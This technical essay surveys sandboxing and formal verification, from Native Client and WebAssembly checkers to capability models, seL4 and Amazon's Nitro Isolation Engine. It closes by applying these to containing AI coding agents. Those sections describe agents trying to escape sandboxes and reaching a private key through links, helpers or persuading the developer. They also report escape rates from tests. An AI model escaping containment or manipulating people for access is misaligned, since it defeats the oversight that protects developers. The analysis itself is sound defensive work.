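On many processors every instruction is four bytes long, so a checker knows where each one begins. On x86 processors, which most PCs use, an instruction can be one to 15 bytes long, and the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. The five bytes `B8 CD 80 00 00` put the number 32,973 into a register. If a program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads `CD 80`, which makes a system call on 32-bit Linux. A checker that read the code only from the beginning would miss that call.

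Google built Native Client to run compiled programs inside web pages. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, describe how the 32-bit x86 version stops a program from jumping to instructions that the checker hasn't read. Each instruction must fit within a single 32-byte block of code. Before a jump to an address that the program has calculated, an extra instruction rounds the address down to a multiple of 32, so a jump to 77 goes to 64. The checker has already read the instruction that starts at each of these multiples.

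Yee and colleagues prove that the program can reach only instructions the checker has read. There are three ways to get to an instruction:

- **Running on from the one before.** The checker read the code in the same order.
- **Jumping to an address written in the code.** The checker looks up each of these addresses and rejects the program if no instruction starts there.
- **Jumping to a calculated address.** The rounding sends the program to the start of a block.

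Native Client used a feature of 32-bit x86 processors to restrict data accesses to a set range of memory, so it didn't need to add calculations to each access. It also left out network system calls and access to local files, and put a second sandbox around the process in case the first one failed.

The proof covered the checker's design but not its code, which had fewer than 600 C statements. Google's early tests found critical defects in the code, and a public contest found more. *RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) presented a replacement checker and proved it correct using Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

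Their theorem is that if the checker accepts a program, and the loader gives it separate regions for code and data, every run stays within those regions. The proof follows the program one instruction at a time. A state is safe if the code and the memory limits are unchanged and the next instruction is one the checker approved. The program moves from any safe state to another safe state after one instruction, or after two if the first only rounds a jump address. A program that starts in a safe state can therefore never leave its regions.

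The theorem is about a mathematical model of the processor that leaves out floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractions), interrupts and programs that run on several processors at once. *SaltShaker*, a later tool from the University of Washington's uwplse research group, compared the model with a separate description of x86 and found seven bugs in the model, which have since been fixed. A bug in the model doesn't necessarily make the checker unsafe, but it means the theorem was about a slightly different processor from the real one.

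The proof also doesn't cover the C version of the checker. Morrisett and colleagues translated the verified checker into C by hand so that it would fit into Native Client. They considered this a reasonable risk because the translation was under 100 lines, and they tested it against Google's checker on more than 2,000 small programs. The C version checked a program with about 200,000 lines of source code in 0.24 seconds, compared with 0.90 seconds for Google's checker.

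### WebAssembly

In 2017, Google announced that it would phase out Native Client in most of Chrome in favour of WebAssembly, or Wasm, an instruction format. Developers can compile programs written in C, Rust and many other languages to Wasm, and a second compiler then turns the Wasm into machine code for a particular processor. Browsers run Wasm, and some cloud companies use it to run many customers' programs inside a single process.

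Wasm builds the confinement into the language:

- **Memory is bounded.** A program reads and writes its main memory by giving a position in one block, and it has no way to refer to an address elsewhere in the process.
- **Calls are typed.** When a program chooses a function as it runs, it gives a position in a table. The compiled code checks that the table has such an entry and that the function takes the expected types of input.
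- **Outside functions come only from the host**, the application that runs the program. Wasm has no instruction for opening a file or a connection. As USENIX's *What if you could run untrusted code* explains, the standard keeps the core language separate from the functions that a host provides.

A program with no host functions can calculate but can't open the key file, even if the program contains the file's exact path. A process with no references in a capability system is limited in the same way.

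The compiler can often enforce the memory limit without a test at each access. Lucet, a Wasm compiler that the cloud company Fastly has used, sets aside eight gigabytes of addresses for each program. Only the first four gigabytes are usable, and the processor stops the program if it touches the rest. Each access uses an address of the form

base + *i* + *k*, where *i* and *k* are both less than 2³².

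The sum is always less than eight gigabytes (2³³ bytes) above the base, so every access falls either in the program's own memory or in the region that blocks access.

All this depends on the compiler working correctly, so the compiler is back in the trusted computing base. After adding the safety checks, compilers rearrange code to make it run faster, and a faulty rearrangement in Lucet once let Wasm code read memory outside its limits. In *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (the Russian proverb "trust, but verify"), Johnson, Thien and colleagues restored the separate checker with VeriWasm, a tool that reads the x86-64 machine code Lucet produces.

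VeriWasm works out whether each register holds the base address of the program's main memory, a number below 2³², or something unknown. It accepts an access to that memory only if the address is the base plus numbers below 2³². It applies similar rules to the program's other memory areas and to jumps, but doesn't check the types of function inputs, because a call with the wrong types still can't leave the sandbox. In tests that included 103 customer programs from Fastly, VeriWasm detected faulty code and raised no false alarms.

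The Coq proof shows that the analysis accepts only safe programs, but it applies to a simplified language with 19 instructions. It doesn't cover the parts of VeriWasm that decode machine code and translate it into that language. VeriWasm also relies on patterns specific to the code Lucet generates, so it can't check the output of every compiler.

Researchers can also prove properties of the compiler itself instead of checking each program it produces. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) did this for Wasm with machine-checked proofs in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*. Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, helped develop a related method that adds the address calculations before a compiler with its own correctness proof produces the machine code, so the same analysis works for three types of processor.

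### The functions that the host supplies

Most useful programs need to read a file or contact a server, so the host has to supply functions for this. Many hosts provide a standard set of 45 functions called WASI. Host functions run with the host's authority and outside the program's memory limit. If one writes data to whatever address the program gives it, the host becomes a confused deputy, which the program can use to write outside its memory even if the limit on its own instructions is perfect.

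*WaVe*, by Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, describes two such faults. One was in Native Client, where a function for shared memory added a starting position to a length and checked that the total was within bounds. Computer arithmetic wraps around when a number gets too large. On a computer with eight-bit numbers, a start of 250 and a length of 10 would add up to 4, which would pass the check for a block of 200 bytes.

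The other fault was in Wasmer, a program for running Wasm. Its function for deleting a directory correctly checked the path and converted it to a safe one, but then gave the operating system the original path. Eight other functions in Wasmer gave it the safe path.

WaVe replaces this layer with host functions written in Rust. Prusti, an automatic verification tool, proves that none of these functions can break the safety policy, whatever inputs the Wasm program gives them. For each function, it proves that if the program's history of actions obeys the policy before a call, the history still obeys it afterward. A program starts with an empty history, which obeys the policy, so the policy holds for any sequence of calls.

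The policy has three parts:

- **Memory.** If the program's memory starts at *b* and has *m* bytes, a host function may read or write *n* bytes at address *p* only if *b* ≤ *p* and *p* + *n* < *b* + *m*, with no sum that wraps around. This rules out the fault in Native Client.
- **Files.** The host assigns each program a root directory, and every path must stay inside it. WaVe first replaces any symbolic links, then requires that the path never climb above the root. The path `foo/../../secret.txt` goes down one level and up two, so WaVe refuses it.
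- **Network.** The program may connect only to addresses on the host's list.

People still have to trust Prusti and the kernel, as well as the 43 lines that state the policy and the 567 lines that describe what each system call does. The proof also assumes that no other program can change the root directory, presumably because such a change could happen after a check but before the use it allows.

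The proof also doesn't show that the host's choices are safe. If the host assigns the developer's home directory as the root, WaVe can open the private key and the proof still holds. If the host adds its own function for running shell commands, the Wasm program can do whatever those commands can do, even if the standard functions work correctly.

### Lightweight Fault Isolation

Yedidia returned to checking machine code directly, this time for ARM64, the processor design in current Macs and many cloud servers. His system, Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), gives each program a four-gigabyte region whose base address is a multiple of four gigabytes. One instruction can then replace the AND and the OR by joining the upper half of the base address to the lower half of the requested address. For simple memory accesses, the processor can do this as part of the access, without taking extra time.

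Yedidia's system can fit about 65,000 confined programs in one process. Its checker processes 34 megabytes of code per second, but the reason to trust the checker is its small size rather than a machine-checked proof that it is correct.

| System | Code it covers | What has a proof | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahbe and colleagues | MIPS and Alpha | No machine-checked proof | About 4% slower, or 18–22% if it also confines reads |
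| Native Client | 32-bit x86 | The design of the jump rules, on paper | About 5% slower on average |
| RockSalt | 32-bit x86, without floating point | The checker, in Coq | Same programs as Native Client |
| VeriWasm | x86-64 code from Lucet | The main analysis, in Coq | Nothing beyond Wasm's own cost |
| WaVe | Host functions on Linux and macOS | The functions' Rust code, with Prusti | Similar to Wasmtime, a popular Wasm runtime |
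| LFI | ARM64 | No machine-checked proof | 6–7% slower, or about 1% if it doesn't confine reads |

A system that confines only a plug-in's writes and jumps stops the plug-in from damaging the application's data but still lets it read secrets such as a key. In 1993, confining reads as well made programs run about a fifth slower, and many later systems left reads unconfined to avoid this slowdown. LFI confines all three with a much smaller slowdown, although the 1993 and LFI papers used different processors and test programs.

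Yedidia also compared LFI with Wasm on the seven test programs that both could run. The fastest Wasm system, which Yedidia had modified to run faster, was about 16% slower than unconfined code. LFI also handles calls to the host quickly. On a cloud server, a call that did nothing took 26 nanoseconds in LFI, 160 in ordinary Linux and about 12,000 in gVisor.

Running several programs in one process creates a weakness. Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start on it early. They discard the results if the prediction is wrong, but the work can leave traces that reveal data through timing. LFI's address calculations also apply during this early work, so a program can't use wrong predictions about its own code to read outside its region. It might still influence the processor's predictions for other programs in the process, and preventing that requires a processor feature that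 wasn't widely available in 2024.

LFI has since moved into mainstream tools. *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) presented support for it in LLVM. According to the LLVM 22.1 documentation, developers can sandbox nearly all existing C and C++ libraries just by recompiling them. The main aim is to contain memory-handling mistakes, which Yedidia and Garfinkel blame for about 70% of bugs in Chrome and Windows, though that figure appears to cover only security bugs. LLVM is a huge compiler, but it doesn't have to be trusted, because the checker still examines the code it produces.

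### Code that a model writes

A checker works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the program. Once an agent has written a program, the control software can compile, check and run it under the same guarantee as any other. RockSalt's theorem, for example, covers every program that its checker accepts, including programs written after the theorem was proved.

Agents often write Python, which the processor doesn't run directly. An interpreter reads the script as data and carries out its instructions. A host can compile the interpreter to Wasm, so that the sandboxed program stays the same whatever script the model writes. The interpreter's memory limit applies to every script, and a script can reach files only through the functions the host gives the interpreter.

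Checking code before it runs doesn't work for interpreters that generate machine code as they run to gain speed, because the checker hasn't seen that code. Narayan (2023) lists such code as a limitation of Wasm's approach, along with speculative execution, in which the processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. He proposes new processor instructions to address both.

Shell commands are even harder to sandbox this way. A coding agent may run `git`, a package installer and a test suite within a minute, and each of these starts other programs. Someone would have to recompile all of them for the sandbox and supply host functions for starting processes, opening files and using the network. Yee and colleagues said Native Client was unsuitable for code that needs to create processes, access files directly or use the network freely, and most of a coding agent's commands do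 at least one of these. The technique fits better when a model writes a self-contained program, such as one that converts a table or calculates a statistic, and the host can supply the data and collect the result.

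## Proofs that an enforcement layer holds

A coding agent runs too many programs for anyone to check each one, so a guarantee about all of them has to come from the layer that handles their requests. Researchers have proved such guarantees for a few kernels and hypervisors. But even a kernel that enforces its rules perfectly will let a process read the developer's private key if those rules allow another process to give it the right to do so.

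### Whether a right can spread

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman turned this worry into a mathematical question. They took Lampson's access matrix and added commands that change it. A command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes processes and files. For example, one command might let a file's owner give any other process permission to read it. They asked whether a particular process could ever acquire a particular right, given a starting matrix and a set of commands.

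Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands, whether a right can leak. The proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine. *Discretionary-Access Control and the Access-Matrix Model* (2006) explains that each state of the machine corresponds to a right, so the machine reaches its final state exactly when the matching right leaks. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore solve the halting problem.

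In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in a proof about a simpler case where each command makes only one change, and the other was in an argument connecting two versions of the question. They repaired both, and the main result still holds.

#### A small take-grant example

The result applies to arbitrary sets of commands, so a designer can avoid the problem by choosing simpler ones. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which an algorithm can answer the question quickly. Their take-grant model has four rules:

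- **Take:** if *A* has the "take" right over *B*, then *A* can copy any right that *B* has.
- **Grant:** if *A* has the "grant" right over *B*, then *A* can give *B* any right that *A* has.
- **Create:** *A* can create a new object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *A* can give up rights it has.

Suppose a helper program can read the private key. It also has the take right over the agent's process, perhaps so that it can collect the agent's results. The agent's process has no rights over the helper or the key. This looks safe, because only the helper can take anything, but four steps are enough to leak the right:

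| Step | Action | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The process creates a box, an object that can store rights | Create | The process can take from the box and grant to it |
| 2 | The helper copies the process's grant right over the box | Take | The helper can grant to the box |
| 3 | The helper puts its right to read the key in the box | Grant | The box holds the right to read the key |
| 4 | The process copies that right from the box | Take | The process can read the key |

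The helper has to cooperate in steps 2 and 3. In the model, any process might cooperate. This is a sensible assumption because a helper can be a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

To find such leaks, an analyst can draw a graph with an arrow for each take or grant right. If these arrows connect only active processes, a process can get the right to read the key exactly when a chain of arrows connects it to a process that already has that right. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter. Passive objects such as files make the test more complicated, but its running time still grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. In the example, the developer can prevent the leak by removing either the helper's take right or its access to the key.

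Landlock avoids the question for a process's own file rights, because each new ruleset can only shrink them.

### Confinement in EROS

EROS was a research operating system built to make this kind of analysis practical. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* (Shapiro, 1996) describes it as a pure capability system.

EROS offered a solution to part of Lampson's confinement problem. Suppose a developer wants to run a stranger's program on a confidential customer list. In EROS, a trusted program called a constructor creates each new copy of the stranger's program and holds the capabilities the copy will start with. The constructor checks whether any of these capabilities would let the copy send data out. Brunswick's *confinement with endogenous verification* (2005) quotes Jonathan Shapiro, the system's designer, explaining that whoever requests the program can learn the result before the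 program starts. The developer can then decide whether to hand over the list.

Unlike a binary checker, the constructor doesn't need to read the program's code, because only the capabilities matter.

Ordinary read-only access isn't enough for this check, because a read-only folder might contain a capability to write to the stranger's log, and the program could use it. EROS therefore has weak capabilities. Any capability that a process reads through a weak one becomes read-only and weak itself (Heiser 2002, lecture notes). The program can still find the capability for the log in the folder, but can't use it to write to the log.

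In 2000, Shapiro and Weber proved that this mechanism works. They modelled a class of capability systems that includes EROS, specifying what each operation does. In outline, let *M* be the set of existing objects that a program could ever change, worked out from the capabilities it starts with and those it could obtain through them. Let *C* be the set of existing objects that it changes in a particular run. Then, for every run,

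*C* ⊆ *M*.

If *M* contains only objects that the developer has authorised, such as a file for the results, the program can't write the customer list anywhere else, no matter who wrote the program or what it does.

The EROS confinement proof is about a model of the design, so a programming mistake in the kernel could still break confinement. The proof also doesn't cover covert channels such as timing. Shapiro (2005), in *confinement with endogenous verification*, accepted that EROS might have bugs, but argued that it at least had a definition of correct behaviour. He thought POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, had none, so nobody could ever show that a POSIX system was correct.

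### seL4

Researchers in Australia extended this kind of proof from the design to the code itself. Their kernel, seL4, uses capabilities and is a microkernel, which means it leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary processes. The verified part is about 10,000 lines long, small enough to meet Anderson's third requirement, unlike Linux.

#### Functional correctness

The team finished its main proof on July 29, 2009. It shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows:

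behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

To prove this, the team matched states of the C code with states of the specification, then showed that whenever the two match, they still match after the kernel's next step. They checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. The proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware all work correctly (Klein 2009).

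A functionally correct kernel responds as specified to any system call a process makes, whatever the arguments. This rules out many common faults, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its assigned memory. But the specification itself could be insecure. A kernel specified to give everyone the private key could be functionally correct, so the researchers needed separate security proofs.

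#### Integrity and confidentiality

The integrity proof shows that an application can't change data without authorisation. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that this guarantee depends on how the developer sets up the system. If the developer gives two components write access to each other, the kernel correctly lets them use it. The security proofs also cover availability, meaning that one application can't interfere with another's access to resources.

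The confidentiality proof shows that an application can't learn another's information without authorisation. It applies between domains, groups of processes that take turns on the processor, rather than between any two processes. NICTA (2013), the research organisation behind the proof, described it as the first of its kind for a general-purpose kernel. The original theorem covered 8,830 lines of C and had strict conditions:

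- Devices couldn't access memory directly.
- The kernel couldn't deliver signals from devices to processes.
- Nobody could change the communication channels between domains while the system ran.
- The theorem didn't cover timing channels.

The domains also had to follow a timetable that developers built into the kernel and couldn't change later. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a verified way to load new timetables. A system can now give its domains long turns while it starts up and shorter ones afterwards.

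#### From C to machine code

A processor runs machine code, so a compiler bug could produce a program that lacks the properties proved for the C code. Heiser (2026) notes that GCC, the compiler used for seL4, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably some bugs. It may also interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from what the proofs assume.

For some processors, automatic tools prove that the machine code GCC produced behaves the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, as in software fault isolation. In *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, Heiser (2021) announced the first such result for a 64-bit processor.

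#### Which version has which proof

A proof applies only to particular versions of seL4 on particular types of processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements:

| Processor type | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, without virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
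| 64-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The 64-bit Arm result is probably the most relevant to coding agents, because their tools need a system such as Linux, and this version of seL4 can run Linux in a virtual machine. The proof would help isolate that virtual machine from other parts of the computer. It wouldn't cover file rules that Linux enforces inside the virtual machine.

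Another version, for systems such as cars that combine critical and less critical tasks, got a functional correctness proof on RISC-V in June 2026. Versions that run one kernel across several processor cores, the usual setup on a laptop, still have no complete proof.

#### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually clear list of what could still go wrong:

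| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model describes | A faulty processor may ignore the kernel's restrictions |
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct | This code handles entry to and exit from the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of startup code are correct | The proofs begin once the kernel is in a valid initial state |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Mistakes could change what the kernel reads from memory |
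| Devices don't misuse direct memory access | A network card, for example, could overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every way for information to flow | A secret could leak through a channel that the model leaves out |

Some computers have hardware that restricts devices' access to memory, but none of the verified versions takes it into account. Drivers for devices with direct memory access therefore need their own proofs.

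The last assumption applies only to confidentiality, and the seL4 Foundation says it is false. The proof covers leaks through the places where the kernel stores data, but not through timing. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't show that seL4 prevents every leak.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Since then, developers have found small defects in every kind of code outside the proofs, including startup code. For instance, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance. The Foundation is reporting on its own kernel, but one would expect this pattern if the proofs are sound.

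### Timing channels

A process can get information about another without reading its memory. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, which is much faster than main memory. If two processes share a cache, the first may push out some of the second's data, which then takes longer to reach. Sison (2026) explains in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that this delay shows which part of memory the first process used.

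Time protection is a set of measures meant to stop one domain from learning about another through timing. When the kernel switches between domains, it clears the parts of the processor that keep traces of earlier work. It gives each domain its own part of any cache it can't clear. It also has to hide how long the clearing took, since that depends on what the previous domain did. If clearing takes between 20 and 50 microseconds, for example, the kernel can always wait until 50 have passed before starting the next domain, so that the delay reveals nothing.

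The kernel can do this only if the hardware supports it. Sison (2026) reports that Ge earlier tested x86 and Arm processors and found that they had no way to clear many of these parts. Some also had no way to turn off the feature responsible, so the kernel couldn't close certain channels. Waiting in software worked well in the tests, but no processor had a built-in way to wait until an exact time. Sison and others are still adding time protection to seL4's proofs, and that work will need suitable hardware.

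Another approach is to design the processor so that programs can't affect each other's timing. In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) formally verified timing isolation for enclaves, which are protected areas for running programs. This shows that a proof can cover timing, but the result depends on hardware support that ordinary processors lack, so it doesn't help someone running an agent on a current laptop.

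### Verified hypervisors

Hypervisors are a natural target for proofs because they can contain a complete Linux system and all the tools an agent needs. But a commercial hypervisor does much more than keep virtual machines apart, and verifying all of its code would be extremely difficult. Researchers usually move the isolation code into a small core and verify only that core.

#### SeKVM

SeKVM is a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. A small core protects each virtual machine's memory, and the rest of KVM and Linux run without direct access to that memory. A flaw outside the core therefore shouldn't expose a virtual machine's private data.

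The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) reports that researchers used Coq, now called Rocq, to prove confidentiality and integrity for a model of the hypervisor. The proofs cover two descriptions of memory. In the simpler one, all processor cores see changes to memory in the same order. The second accounts for real processors, which may let different cores see changes in different orders to save time. This can break code that works under the simpler description.

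SeKVM is a research system. Ordinary KVM isn't divided the same way, so the proofs don't apply to most virtual machines that run on KVM.

#### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified component in commercial use, keeps customers' virtual machines apart on cloud servers with Graviton5 processors. Amazon announced it in December 2025, and InfoQ (2026) reported that it became generally available with those servers in June 2026.

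The engine is based on the separation kernel, an idea John Rushby named in 1981. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, Amazon's larger hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them. It can no longer access their data directly and must call the engine for any operation that touches that data. The engine also controls the second stage of address translation, which limits the memory each virtual machine can access.

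Amazon's confidentiality proof compares two possible states of the server. Imagine two machines that each have one public value, which an observer can see, and one private value:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Public value before | 0 | 0 |
| Private value before | 0 | 1 |
| Public value after a step that sets it to 1 if the private value is 1 | 0 | 1 |

The observer couldn't tell the machines apart before the step but can afterwards, so the step has leaked the private value. To rule this out, Amazon's researchers prove that if two states *s* and *t* look the same to an observer, they still look the same after any step covered by the proof:

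*s* ≈ *t* implies step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*).

A proof can compare all possible runs, while Schneider's monitors have access to only one. If every step preserves the relation being proved, so does any sequence of steps. The full theorem makes exceptions for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release.

#### What Amazon has proved so far

Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, up from about 260,000 in Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*. They have proved functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity for these parts of the engine:

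- The main requests for managing virtual machines.
- Power management inside virtual machines.
- Various utility requests.
- Some of the code that handles memory faults and similar events.

The proof doesn't yet cover the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices, or the management of PCI devices, such as network cards. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* also lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions. seL4 therefore has the stronger result on compilers, though only for the processors where tools have checked its machine code.

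Amazon describes Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proof covers only part of one component. A flaw in the unverified device code could presumably still break isolation. The proof is still a major result because it covers code that runs on commercial servers and protects customers without any action on their part. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the source code and proofs, which would make the result easier to trust.

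The engine separates one virtual machine from another. If a company runs ten agents on these servers in containers inside a single virtual machine, the proof doesn't show that those agents are isolated from each other.

Other verified products may follow. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Neutrality is building Atoll, a cloud platform that extends seL4's proofs to keep customers' work separate.

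### Three kinds of claim

People often call a sandbox "secure" based on very different evidence, which may cover one program, every program that fits a model, or only the runs that somebody tested.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Does it cover a new process? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about one program | This program obeys the policy on every input | No |
| Proof about an enforcement layer | Any process in the model obeys the policy | Yes, if it stays within the model |
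| Tests | These processes obeyed the policy in these runs | No |

#### One checked program

A proof about one program needs a fixed process, since the proof may no longer apply if someone changes the program.

AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Until recently, this kind of work took experts years. Each proof still applies only to a particular library and does not cover scripts that an agent writes later.

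AI can also help to verify enforcement layers. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Linux is far larger and changes constantly, so it is much harder to verify, but AI may make the work of writing proofs less of an obstacle than it was for Anderson.

#### Every program within a model

The main proofs about EROS, seL4 and Nitro don't depend on what the contained program is trying to do, so they can cover an AI agent that adapts.

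Let *S* be the set of safe states and *A* the set of actions that a process can attempt in the model. To prove that the system always stays safe, it is enough to establish two facts:

1. The system starts in a state in *S*.
2. For every state *s* in *S* and every action *a* in *A*, the state after *a* is also in *S*.

Suppose an agent tries to open the private key and gets an error. It then tries a link to the key, asks a helper for the file, and finally writes a new program to search for another way. Each attempt may depend on everything the agent has learned so far. In mathematical terms, the agent has some strategy *f* that chooses its next action from the history:

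*a*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*a*₁, *r*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *r*ₙ),

where each *r* is the system's response. The proof doesn't mention *f*. Whatever *f* chooses is still in *A*, and fact 2 already covers every action in *A*. A cleverer agent may choose better actions, but it doesn't get any new ones.

The proof depends on the enforcement layer and the theorem's conditions staying the same. A company could replace the model behind its agent without affecting the proof. But the researchers would have to check the proof again if the company updated the kernel or if someone broke one of the conditions, for example by adding a communication channel that the confidentiality theorem doesn't allow.

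Fact 2 holds only within the model, so it gives no protection against an action that the model leaves out, such as one that exploits a hardware flaw. A more capable agent is more likely to find such an action. seL4's recent 17.0.0 release fixed problems in versions without proofs and in code that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them. The Foundation doesn't say how thoroughly Anthropic searched the verified code, so this isn't a test of the proofs. But it does suggest that a capable agent would have the best chance of finding flaws in unverified code.

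#### The processes actually tested

Tests can't support the same conclusion. Suppose an agent makes 300 attempts to escape a sandbox and every one fails. If the attempts are independent and future attempts are like them, a standard calculation gives an upper limit on the escape rate, with 95% confidence, of about

3 / 300 = 1%.

That may help predict how the same agent will behave in the same conditions. It doesn't help much with a different agent, because a new agent's attempts aren't more samples of the old agent's behavior. If the new agent can find a flaw that the old one couldn't, it might succeed every time.

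*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests and was better at finding vulnerabilities. The lower escape rate is encouraging about the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the sandboxes got stronger. If someone persuaded the model to try harder, its greater skill could make an escape more likely.

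Tests are still valuable alongside proofs. The seL4 developers run hundreds of tests for every change to the code, to check the parts assumed to be correct in the proofs and whether the specification matches what the developers intended. A failed test can show that an assumption is wrong, which the proof can't do.

### What every model leaves out

Any proof that an enforcement layer holds describes a simplified computer. Real hardware can wear out or have design flaws, and the seL4 Foundation points out that a cosmic ray can change a value in memory. No proof about software can prevent these faults. Engineers can include them in the model, but then they have to make assumptions about how many occur and what kind.

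Information can also leak through an effect that the model leaves out. Researchers can model timing, as Lau and colleagues did, but a physical computer also uses power and gives off heat. Airlock's guarantees similarly exclude physical attacks and some covert channels.

Even if a proof can show that the kernel follows the policy's rules, the developer may have chosen the wrong rules.

The proof's formal model also leaves out people. An agent that can't read the key may still be able to persuade the developer to share it or to approve wider access.
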